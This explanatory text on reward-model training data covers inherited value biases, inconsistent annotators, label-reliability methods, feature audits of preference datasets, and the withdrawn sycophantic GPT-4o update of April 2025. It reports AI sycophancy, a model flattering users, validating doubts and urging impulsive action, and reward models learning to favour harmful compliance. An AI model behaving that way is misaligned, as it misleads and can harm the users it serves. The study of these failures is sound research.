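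The same methods did work when the researchers mixed harmful examples into harmless data. They also found that training on a narrow part of the data, such as coding problems alone, could reproduce most of the general assistant-like behaviours. A model that becomes consoling after training on coding problems can't have learned this from consoling examples in that data. It's more likely that the manner was already available from pretraining and that almost any fine-tuning would have brought it out.

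### Measuring values over a whole vocabulary

Reward models start from pretrained language models too. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the starting model's value biases remain in the reward model. They used questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with single words as possible answers. For some analyses, they scored every token in the reward model's vocabulary, so they didn't have to guess in advance which answers would score highest.

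To measure values from the rankings, they used psychologists' word lists for two broad dimensions, agency (individual goals, with words like "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, with words like "love" and "family"). They compared ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, across 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

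In scoring answers for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just a preference for certain words. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The ten models aren't fully independent, since a few developers made most of them. But one developer used the same preference data on both base models, and the top answer was a form of "Love" for Gemma and "Freedom" for Llama.

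The difference was already there in the language models. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave to these words, both after instruction tuning and in the purely pretrained versions. They also compared the two families over the whole vocabulary, with a score based on the same log-ratio as DPO's implicit reward. If $p$ is a token's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama, the score is

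$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

The first factor keeps rare tokens from dominating. Suppose Llama gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.5 and Gemma gives it 0.1. The score is 0.3 × 1.61 = 0.48. A rare token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a trillion has a much larger log-ratio, 6.9, but a score of almost zero. In the actual comparison of two small models, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model.

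### One set of labels on different base models

Published reward models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same comparisons, loss and training settings for both. Every 1,000 steps, they saved each model and ranked the vocabulary again.

With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap in values was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed until roughly a third of the way through training, and then stayed the same. A second series used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another collection, and the gap was smaller with more data. Mostly removing the gap between Llama and Gemma took around 100,000 comparisons.

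That number isn't a general threshold. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma one, and the gap remained after training on the largest set. Two reward models from other researchers, one on each base, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it may also preserve its values. The training curves also come from a single question with one-word answers. None of these experiments measured sycophancy, so how much of it a reward model inherits is still unknown.

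The effect of a dataset can depend on the base model. Among the words whose scores changed most during training on the same Skywork comparisons, agency words such as "choice" rose in the Gemma model, while communion words such as "families" rose in the Llama model. Attributing the change in communion scores to the dataset would give it a positive total on Llama and a negative one on Gemma. In both cases, the labels moved the model away from where it started.

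### What annotators can be responsible for

Semivalues are averages of changes in utility, so they leave out whatever the model did before training and don't attribute inherited biases to any annotator. In the earlier example with two sources and a question about the Great Wall, the answer the starting model ranked highest already had a flattery rating of 10, and neither source's value includes any of that.

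That works only if the baseline shows the bias, and with an ordinary reward model it usually doesn't. The layer that outputs the score starts with random weights, so before training the model scores the flattering answer higher in about half the pairs, regardless of what its base model learned. The inherited preference appears once some labels have trained that layer. The empty coalition therefore has a utility near zero, and the attribution divides the whole final bias among the annotators, including the part that none of them taught. Checking the base model's own probabilities for the flattering and correct answers gives some warning, since Christian and colleagues found the same bias there as in the reward models.

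A better check is to train two base models on the same labels, each with and without the suspected annotators' comparisons. The first row below uses the utilities from the example with annotators A, B and C, and the second row is invented.

| | All labels | Without A and B | Effect of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First base model | 12 | −4 | 16 |
| Second base model | 4 | −12 | 16 |

Here A and B's labels add 16 points of flattery on either base model, and switching the base model changes flattery by 8 points with either set of labels, so the two effects add without interacting. If removing A and B lowered flattery by 16 points on the first base model but only 3 on the second, their labels would be bringing out something in the first model, and a single number for their responsibility would not show that. Each of the four combinations of base model and labels needs a few training runs with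 different seeds.

Two base models can also share a bias, perhaps because both learned from similar internet text. Flattery would then be equally high in both rows, which would wrongly suggest that the base models aren't the cause. The column without A and B helps detect a shared bias. If flattery stays high on both bases after the developer removes every annotator whose labels favour it, the remaining labels or the shared pretraining must be responsible.

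More comparisons narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma even though no annotator had created it. So a developer whose reward model inherited a bias from its base model, and who has no bad labels to delete, can add comparisons that favour the opposite behaviour or start from a different base model.

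## Inconsistent annotators in the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets

Attribution can show that an annotator's labels changed a reward model, but not whether the annotator would give the same labels again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked this in the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They report that excluding inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These figures describe changes in labels. They didn't retrain a reward model, and they call the effect on one an open question.

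### Two sets of ratings

PRISM contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers, according to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). The participants came from 75 countries and wrote their own prompts. *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that the model with the highest first score gave all the remaining answers in the conversation, and the participant scored two of them at every later turn. A participant scored the same answer twice only when a prompt such as "Hello" came up again.

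For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum harm). A language model had written eleven versions of each of 5,692 prompts, from harmless to clearly harmful, and the researchers picked a set with many borderline cases. Participants saw only the prompts, without responses, so their ratings aren't preference comparisons.

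### How the study measured inconsistency

Ghafouri and colleagues first looked for pairs of similar items that one person had rated at least 15 points apart. They found 136 among 683 candidate pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms (36%). Both rates include rating differences that make sense. In about half of the 136 PRISM pairs, the two answers weren't identical. The PluriHarms rate comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and four of those pairs contain noticeably different requests.

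The clearest evidence of inconsistency is 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator gave different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to "non-attitudes", where the annotator has no real preference but has to enter a number. They classed another 14 as preferences that the annotator made up on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer can seem balanced or evasive. These classifications are the researchers' own interpretations. The researchers examined only inconsistent cases, so the 44 don't show how common the problem is.

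PluriHarms includes three requests that each appear as two differently worded prompts. About 17% of the time, an annotator's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated two versions of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

The two headline results use another measure. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For every theme in which an annotator had rated at least five prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

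$$\text{inconsistency ratio}=\frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of their ratings in random groups of the same size}}$$

If someone's ratings of privacy prompts have a variance of 300, and random groups of their ratings have an average variance of 600, the ratio is 0.5. Ghafouri and colleagues take a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

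### What the cut-off removed

The cut-off was the median ratio, so the "inconsistent" group is half of the annotators. The more consistent half rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one of them moves the overall average by only half that gap, or 6.6 points.

The 18.6% comes from a simulation of a small annotation budget. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it scored above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, excluding the inconsistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and excluding the consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure appears to add the two, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Some of the 17 changes would probably happen with any random half of the annotators, since so many prompts are borderline, but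 the study has no such comparison.

A high ratio can also reflect careful judgement. The prompts range from harmless to harmful by design, so someone who rates a harmless privacy question 5 and a dangerous one 95 has a higher variance within that theme than someone who rates every privacy question around 80. Ratings near 100 also have little room to vary, which could explain part of the link between consistency and severity.

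In the study's statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the ratio's variance, and differences between annotators for about 11%. Annotators' age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the variance, so a developer couldn't use them to screen annotators in advance.

### Random flips and steady bias

The effect of unreliable labels on a reward model depends on whether the errors have a direction. Suppose an annotator prefers answer A with probability $p$ but records the opposite choice with probability $\rho$, whatever the content. The label favours A if they prefer A and record it correctly, or prefer B and slip:

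$$p(1-\rho)+(1-p)\rho=(1-2\rho)p+\rho$$

The table starts from a true preference of 80% and shows the score gap that a Bradley–Terry model would learn.

| Flip rate $\rho$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels favouring A | 80% | 74% | 68% | 62% | 56% | 50% |
| Score gap | 1.39 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0 |

Random flips weaken the preference, but A stays ahead until half the labels are flipped. The main drawback is that the developer needs more labels. At a flip rate of 0.3, A's lead over an even split falls from 30 points to 12, so establishing it takes at least six times as many labels.

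A steady bias can do more damage than random errors while changing fewer labels. Suppose 40% of unbiased labels would favour a flattering answer and 60% the correct one, but in a fraction $b$ of cases the annotator picks the flattering answer regardless. The flattering answer's share of the labels becomes $0.4(1-b)+b$. If $b$ is 0.2, that share is 52%, so the reward model learns the wrong order even though the bias changed only 12% of the labels. Random flips at a rate of 0.2 change 20% of the labels but leave the flattering answer at 44%.

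The order reverses here once $b$ exceeds one sixth. If only 20% of unbiased labels favoured flattery, $b$ would have to exceed 37.5%, so closely contested comparisons reverse at a smaller $b$. Collecting more labels from the same annotators only increases the model's confidence in the wrong order.

Repeating some items can reveal random flips. If an annotator has a firm preference and flips at rate $\rho$, two labels on the same comparison agree with probability $1-2\rho(1-\rho)$, so 82% agreement implies a flip rate of 10%. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator. The estimate is still rough with 20 repeats, since one standard error either side of 82% corresponds to flip rates from about 5% to 16%. This test can't detect a steady bias, because an annotator who always picks the flattering answer gives the same label every time.

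### Estimating reliability from overlapping labels

When several people label the same comparison, a developer can estimate their error rates without knowing the correct labels. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It gives each annotator a table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix, for the label they would choose given each possible correct label. The calculation alternates between two steps:

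1. Use the current error rates to estimate the probability of each possible correct label.
2. Use those probabilities to update every annotator's error rates, then return to step 1 until the numbers settle.

Suppose annotator X is right 90% of the time, Y and Z are each right 60% of the time, and the two answers are equally likely to be better before the votes are counted. X picks the first answer, and Y and Z pick the second. These votes have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the first answer is better, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if the second is. The first answer is therefore better with probability 0.144/0.180, or 80%, although it lost the vote. In the next step, this comparison counts as 0.8 of a correct label for X and 0.2 of one each for Y and Z.

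*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, ICML 2026) builds annotator reliability into DPO. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), estimates the most probable label for each comparison, drops likely ties, and weights the remaining comparisons by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. If five equally reliable annotators split three to two, the comparison gets a weight of 0.51, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous vote.

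One test of RGPO used MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons labelled by 227 annotators. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained with ordinary DPO, beat a GPT-4 model's answers 35.6% of the time after a correction for length. RGPO raised this to 38.3%. Relabelling and dropping ties alone gave 37.5%, while weighting alone gave 35.8%, so most of the gain came from choosing different training pairs. The share of comparisons classed as ties rose from 12% to 29%.

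A better model doesn't prove that the method found the unreliable annotators. RGPO also improved results on HelpSteer2, which has no annotator IDs, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of ratings as a separate annotator. On MultiPref, most annotators with very low reliability scores had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate, so a developer shouldn't exclude someone based on such a score.

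A shared bias is a more serious problem. Suppose annotators A, B and C from the earlier example all label the same pairs, and A and B keep choosing flattery while C chooses the correct answer. The Dawid–Skene method starts from the majority vote, so it would rate A and B as reliable and C as unreliable. Giving C less weight would then increase the flattery. *RE-PO* (2025) could have the same problem, because it lowers an annotator's reliability when their labels conflict with the preferences the model is learning.

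### Flip probabilities without annotator codes

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, AAAI 2026) estimates a flip probability for each comparison instead of each person. Its method, flipping-aware DPO, uses the same formula as before, replacing the model's probability $p$ for the recorded choice with $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)$, but here $\varepsilon$ is the estimated chance that the label on that comparison is flipped. A small model predicts $\varepsilon$ from the length of the answers, how predictable their text is and how far apart the language model scores them.

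In the Great Wall comparison, the label's push towards flattery was 0.69. This push falls to 0.20 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 and to zero if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.7, the label instead pushes towards the correct answer by 0.15.

After Xu and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a Llama model trained with their method chose the right answer in 78.9% of clean test pairs, compared with 65.0% for ordinary DPO. This test suits the method because they flipped comparisons according to features such as length, which left a pattern to learn. The flips also weren't random in the sense used above, since certain kinds of comparison were nearly always reversed. On the original labels, a smaller model's win rate was no better than with ordinary DPO (66.9% against 67.0%). The method could also learn to treat real but unusual preferences as flips, for example if a minority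 of annotators prefer short answers.

These methods need different information from the semivalues described earlier:

| Method | Annotator codes | Several people per comparison | Target set | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | yes | no, but each person labels some items twice | no | none |
| Dawid–Skene and RGPO | yes | yes | no | none to estimate reliability |
| Flipping-aware DPO | no | no | no | one small model |
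| Semivalues for annotators | yes | no | yes | many models, unless approximated |

The Dawid–Skene method would work well for PluriHarms, where everyone rated every prompt, but poorly for PRISM, where people wrote their own. Semivalues don't require annotators to rate the same prompts, and they can identify flipped labels if the developer has trusted examples to test on. They can also show that A and B contributed to flattery even though most annotators agreed with them, because the target set is a standard independent of the annotators.

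### When disagreement isn't an error

Reliability models assume that each comparison has a correct label, but *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where this is doubtful. Three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 AI answers to invented mental-health messages. Their agreement on the rubric's eight factors ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is the usual minimum for acceptable agreement. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

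The differences were consistent, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. The gaps alone could mean that one psychiatrist tended to give lower scores, but in interviews the psychiatrists described coherent and incompatible approaches that prioritized immediate safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context. If one psychiatrist rates an answer 1 and another rates it 5, the average of 3 represents neither view. A reliability model might instead treat the two who agree more often as correct and the third as incompetent. With only three raters, the study shows that such disagreement exists, but not how common it is.

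A developer therefore has to decide what role the annotators have before giving any of them less weight. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possible roles.

Under "extension", annotators apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to check, so low agreement with the developer's labels is a good reason to down-weight an annotator. OpenAI used agreement with its researchers to choose annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF.

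Under "evidence", annotators help establish what is true or what a community thinks. Reliability models make sense when expertise matters, as in judging whether a medication dose is correct. But when the question is whether a joke offends people, removing dissenters would distort the answer, because the spread of opinion is part of it.

Under "authority", a representative group decides how the model should behave because the group has a right to a say. Coyne argues that it makes little sense to treat people as stakeholders and then remove them for disagreeing.

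Annotators who contradict themselves are usually better candidates for down-weighting than those who disagree with others, since someone who clicks at random provides neither evidence nor a considered decision. But the remedy depends on why they are inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding or down-weighting non-attitudes, but improving the question when people form a preference on the spot.

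Coyne also recommends separating the qualities that annotators judge. In the Great Wall comparison, a developer could give less weight to someone who keeps marking false statements as accurate, but still count their view of whether the correction sounds rude. Excluding half of the PluriHarms annotators is harder to defend if the aim is to learn what a community considers harmful. The excluded half was more permissive on average, so the remaining ratings would make the participants as a whole look stricter than they were.

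## Describing what a dataset and its annotators prefer

Semivalues and influence functions can only trace a behaviour an investigator has already chosen to measure. An auditor who never tests whether a reward model prefers bullet points won't find out which labels caused that preference. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start from the data instead. They identify how the answers in a dataset differ, describe each difference in words and estimate which ones annotators favour.

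### From two answers to a list of features

The method first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the meaning of the text. It then subtracts answer B's embedding from answer A's, which gives a list that represents how the two answers differ but that people can't interpret directly.

A sparse autoencoder makes this difference readable. It is a small neural network that compresses the 1,536 numbers into 32, called features, and is trained to rebuild the original list from them. Movva and colleagues let an average of only four features be nonzero for each pair. With so few available, the network rebuilds the list best when each feature represents a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as one answer having headings and the other having none.

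Each feature has a sign. In the Great Wall comparison, a feature for praising the user might be +2 because answer A contains praise and answer B doesn't. If the answers were swapped, it would be −2. A feature for numbered lists would be zero either way.

To describe a feature, Movva and colleagues showed GPT-5 five pairs of answers for which the feature had large values and asked what distinguished the answers in each pair. A smaller model then judged which answer fitted the description better in 300 other pairs. They kept the description only if these judgements correlated significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features had descriptions that passed, compared with 5 when they replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data.

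This test is fairly easy to pass. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, and a description with that correlation accounts for only 3% of the variation in the feature. Movva and colleagues recommend reading examples before relying on any description.

The last step is a logistic regression for each feature:

$$P(\text{A preferred})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's value, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\beta_j$ measures how well the feature predicts the label. Without the length term, any feature that makes an answer longer could look preferred just because annotators like long answers.

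Movva and colleagues report each feature's effect as the change in answer A's predicted win rate from pairs where answer B has more of the feature to pairs where A has more. Because the answers are in random order, an effect of −31 points means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and the other wins about 65.5%.

### What the answers let annotators express

The first two steps don't use the labels. They identify a dataset's "measurable preferences", the features on which its paired answers differ. If both answers to every prompt are equally flattering, annotators can't show whether they like flattery. "Expressed preferences" are the features that predict which answer annotators chose.

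PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the two datasets measure different things. PRISM's answers differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages at all, such as whether it gives information about abortion or declines to discuss it. Community Alignment's answers differ more in content, such as luxury versus budget travel. PRISM drew its first answers independently from different language models, while Community Alignment had one model write deliberately diverse answers.

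*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* shows that preference labels can have little effect on a model's values when the answers being compared vary too little. The researchers had a language model relabel PRISM's comparisons to favour one set of values at a time, such as traditional ones, and trained Llama models on the result. The labels consistently favoured those values, but the fine-tuned models expressed them hardly more than the original models did, beating them in only about half of comparisons. When the researchers replaced PRISM's answers with deliberately diverse ones, the win rates rose to around 70–90%. In a related test on everyday prompts, sets of four ordinary answers included a traditional one 15% of the time, compared with 60% for the diverse sets.

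A feature list can reveal such a gap only to someone who knows what should be on it. The autoencoder learns differences that occur in the data, so a difference missing from the data is also missing from the list. Rare differences may be missing too, because the average feature is active in an eighth of the pairs. An auditor could write down the contrasts that matter, such as agreeing with a mistaken user versus correcting them, and look for a feature that matches each one. This check needs no labels, so a developer can do it before paying annotators.

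Sycophancy is particularly easy to miss because the embeddings cover only the answers, and whether an answer agrees with the user depends on the prompt. Movva and colleagues also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, where sycophancy would be easiest to detect. A list with no feature for sycophancy is therefore weak evidence that the dataset doesn't reward it.

### Preferences in seven datasets

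Movva and colleagues applied the method to LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF, a newer version of the Reddit data in SHP, and the preference data for the Tulu 3 language models. The table lists some of the features they found.

| Dataset | Feature | Effect on win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
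| LMArena | uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | has a neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
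| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| Reddit | makes a joke instead of giving guidance | +3 | 11% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| Tulu 3 | uses coherent, fluent language | +43 | 10% |

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so similar features from different datasets may not match exactly. For a fairer comparison, Movva and colleagues had a language model check 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets for the same features. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly favoured an informal tone, whereas the largest effect in PRISM was a preference against it. Reddit users liked answers that took a critical stance, but Community Alignment's annotators disliked them.

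Developers often train on several datasets together, and their opposing preferences can cancel out. A refusal wins about 34.5% of the time in LMArena, while in PKU-SafeRLHF the answer that doesn't fulfil the harmful request wins about 67% of the time. In an equal mixture, refusals would win about 51% of the time. A reward model that couldn't tell the two datasets' prompts apart would learn almost nothing about when to refuse.

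The descriptions don't explain why annotators chose as they did. In Community Alignment, annotators may have penalised sustainability for reasons other than hostility to environmentalism, since 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. In one example, a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand. The annotators probably just wanted an answer to the question. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

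The features also leave out part of what reward models learn. Movva and colleagues compared how well the features and a fine-tuned reward model predicted labels. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over chance on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so they miss most of the predictable pattern in the HH-RLHF labels.

### Reversing a thousand LMArena labels

In the LMArena pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature, one model typically refuses a sexual or otherwise harmful request and the other fulfils it. Annotators nearly always chose the response that fulfilled the request. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of these labels and trained Llama 3.2 3B reward models on the original and altered data.

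They measured safety with *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Its safety section has 450 prompts, each with one answer that declines the request and three that comply. The reward model is right only if it scores the declining answer highest, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Reversing 1,000 labels raised accuracy from 8.9% to 46.2%. The reported 37% gain is in percentage points, and accuracy rose more than fivefold. Accuracy on the other sections, which include maths and instruction-following, didn't change significantly.

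At 46.2%, the reward model was still wrong more often than right, and leading reward models score around 90% or more on this section. Declining is always the right answer here, so a reward model that always favoured refusals would score 100%. A developer should therefore also check that the reward model still scores helpful answers above refusals when a request sounds dangerous but is harmless. Movva and colleagues don't report a comparison with a simpler way of choosing labels, such as searching for answers that begin with an apology, and they didn't train a language model with the altered reward model.

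### Weights for individual annotators

A dataset's average preference can hide disagreement between its annotators. Movva and colleagues used Community Alignment to estimate how much each feature's weight varies between people. They assumed that the annotators' weights for feature $j$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\beta_j$ and standard deviation $\tau_j$.

Annotators differed most in their preference for prose or lists, which had a mean of −0.37 (negative values favour lists) and a standard deviation of 0.42. No other feature had a standard deviation above 0.22. The model estimates that 18% of annotators prefer prose.

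A few labels can't establish one person's weight on their own, so the method pulls the estimate towards the average. If $b_a$ is the weight suggested by annotator $a$'s labels alone and $s$ is its standard error, the combined estimate is approximately

$$\hat\beta_{j,a}\approx\beta_j+\frac{\tau_j^2}{\tau_j^2+s^2}\,(b_a-\beta_j)$$

With $n$ comparisons, $s$ is roughly $2/\sqrt n$. Suppose the weight estimated from an annotator's own labels is +0.5, a clear preference for prose. After 11 comparisons, $s$ is 0.6 and the combined estimate is −0.08, still slightly in favour of lists. After 100 comparisons, $s$ is 0.2 and the combined estimate is +0.34.

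Movva and colleagues estimated the average weights from the annotators with the fewest labels. For each of the other annotators, they adjusted only the weight for prose, using between 1 and 16 of that person's conversations, and then predicted the person's choices in the remaining conversations. With 16 conversations, AUC improved by 1.1%, or about 0.01. The gain is small partly because the prose feature appears in only 16% of pairs. When only a few conversations were available, choosing those where the answers differed most in format gave larger gains.

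For an audit, the weights are more useful than the improvement in prediction. The redundant annotators A and B would both get high weights for flattery, because each weight comes from that person's own labels, whereas leave-one-out gives them both zero. But a weight doesn't show how much those labels changed the reward model. The weights are also imprecise. For an annotator with the median 67 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.24, which is larger than the real variation between people for nearly every feature, so only annotators with very unusual preferences would stand out. Someone who labels inconsistently would tend to get weights near zero, much like someone who doesn't care about the feature.

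Another option is to have annotators check the description. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), participants made 20 choices about moral dilemmas or films, and some could correct the preferences that a model inferred from each choice. Removing wrong inferences improved accuracy by 4.5 percentage points for the dilemmas. It didn't improve accuracy for films, but participants still preferred the corrected summary of their tastes. An annotator's agreement with a description is therefore not good evidence that the description predicts their labels.

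### Preferences as written principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) summarises preferences as written principles, without using an autoencoder. A language model reads each comparison and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests how well each of these reproduces the dataset's preference labels. The best principles form a "constitution", which Findeis et al. check by having a language model use it to label new comparisons.

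Findeis and colleagues tested their method of drawing principles from preference comparisons on a set of human preferences with all the labels reversed. The language model GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed labels by default, but with 66% when it followed principles drawn from 65 comparisons. So the method can describe tastes that the language model doesn't share, and it needs few enough labels to try on one annotator. The researchers call the principles a "lossy" and non-unique summary, since different principles may reproduce the same labels equally well.

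Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking ten features and ten principles from each. 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted the labels after controlling for length, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles were usually broader, and none captured LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, more principles than features remained significant when the regression included both, so an auditor could reasonably use both methods.

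### Whether the reward model learned the feature

The size of a feature's effect on annotators' labels is a poor guide to its effect on a reward model's scores. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined the training data of four reward models and found that when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. On pairs edited to differ mainly in one feature, the models relied on features like jargon much more than people did. Averaged over length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

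An auditor can test the reward model directly by editing answers. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what behaviour explained the higher score in each pair of answers. They then added that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Only 35–38% of the explanations passed both tests, with the addition raising the score and the removal lowering it. Some failures may be due to clumsy rewriting, but a plausible explanation is clearly not enough to establish what the model rewards. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) avoids part of the problem by putting the autoencoder inside the reward model, so that its features contribute to the score.

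These tests show what a reward model responds to, but not which labels caused the response. To find that out, the developer has to change the labels and retrain. Movva and colleagues did this for refusals, and the jump in accuracy is good evidence that those labels affected the reward model. They didn't do it for sustainability or bullet points. A developer could reverse the labels where one of those features is strongest, reverse the same number of random labels as a control, and retrain with several seeds. If the scores on edited answers changed much more after the targeted reversal than after the random one, the labels with that feature would be at least partly responsible for the reward model's response to it.

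## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model it offered in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI thinks a new reward signal, built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, helped weaken the signal that had been restraining sycophancy. The suspected cause is therefore a source of feedback and its weight in training, and the company's explanation doesn't involve bad annotators or wrong labels.

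### The release and the tests before it

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

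Among other changes, the update brought in fresher data and altered how the model used feedback and memory. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The new model generally did well in offline tests, including those of behaviour. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, the small group with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

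The A/B tests were a weak safeguard because thumbs ratings are one of their metrics. A model trained to get a thumbs-up should score well on that metric whether it has become more useful or just more flattering.

### What OpenAI established and what it inferred

The dates, the contents of the update and the test results come from OpenAI's own records, but its causal explanation is more tentative. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change may have contributed. It believes that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, and says user feedback likely amplified the shift. It has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

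Restoring the old version removed all the changes at once, so it can't show which one caused the sycophancy. To measure the effect of the thumbs signal, a developer would have to retrain the updated model without it, and preferably run a second test with a lower weight on it. OpenAI reports no such run, and it doesn't disclose the weights or the size of the increase in sycophancy. The thumbs signal is a plausible cause, but how much it contributed is unknown.

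The changes had looked beneficial when the company tested them individually. Suppose three changes together add 12 points to a flattery score, but have no effect individually or in pairs. Testing each change alone would show no effect, while removing any one from the finished update would lower the score by 12 points. Each change has a Shapley value of 4 points. Leave-one-out testing identifies all three causes here, although it missed the redundant annotators A and B.

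### How a weight can reverse the winner

In the Great Wall example, suppose a primary reward model gives a higher score to the correct answer, and a second model, trained on user feedback, gives a higher score to the answer that agrees with the user. The total reward is the primary score plus $w$ times the feedback score. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Primary score | Feedback score | Total, $w=0$ | Total, $w=0.5$ | Total, $w=1$ |
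|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Correct | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

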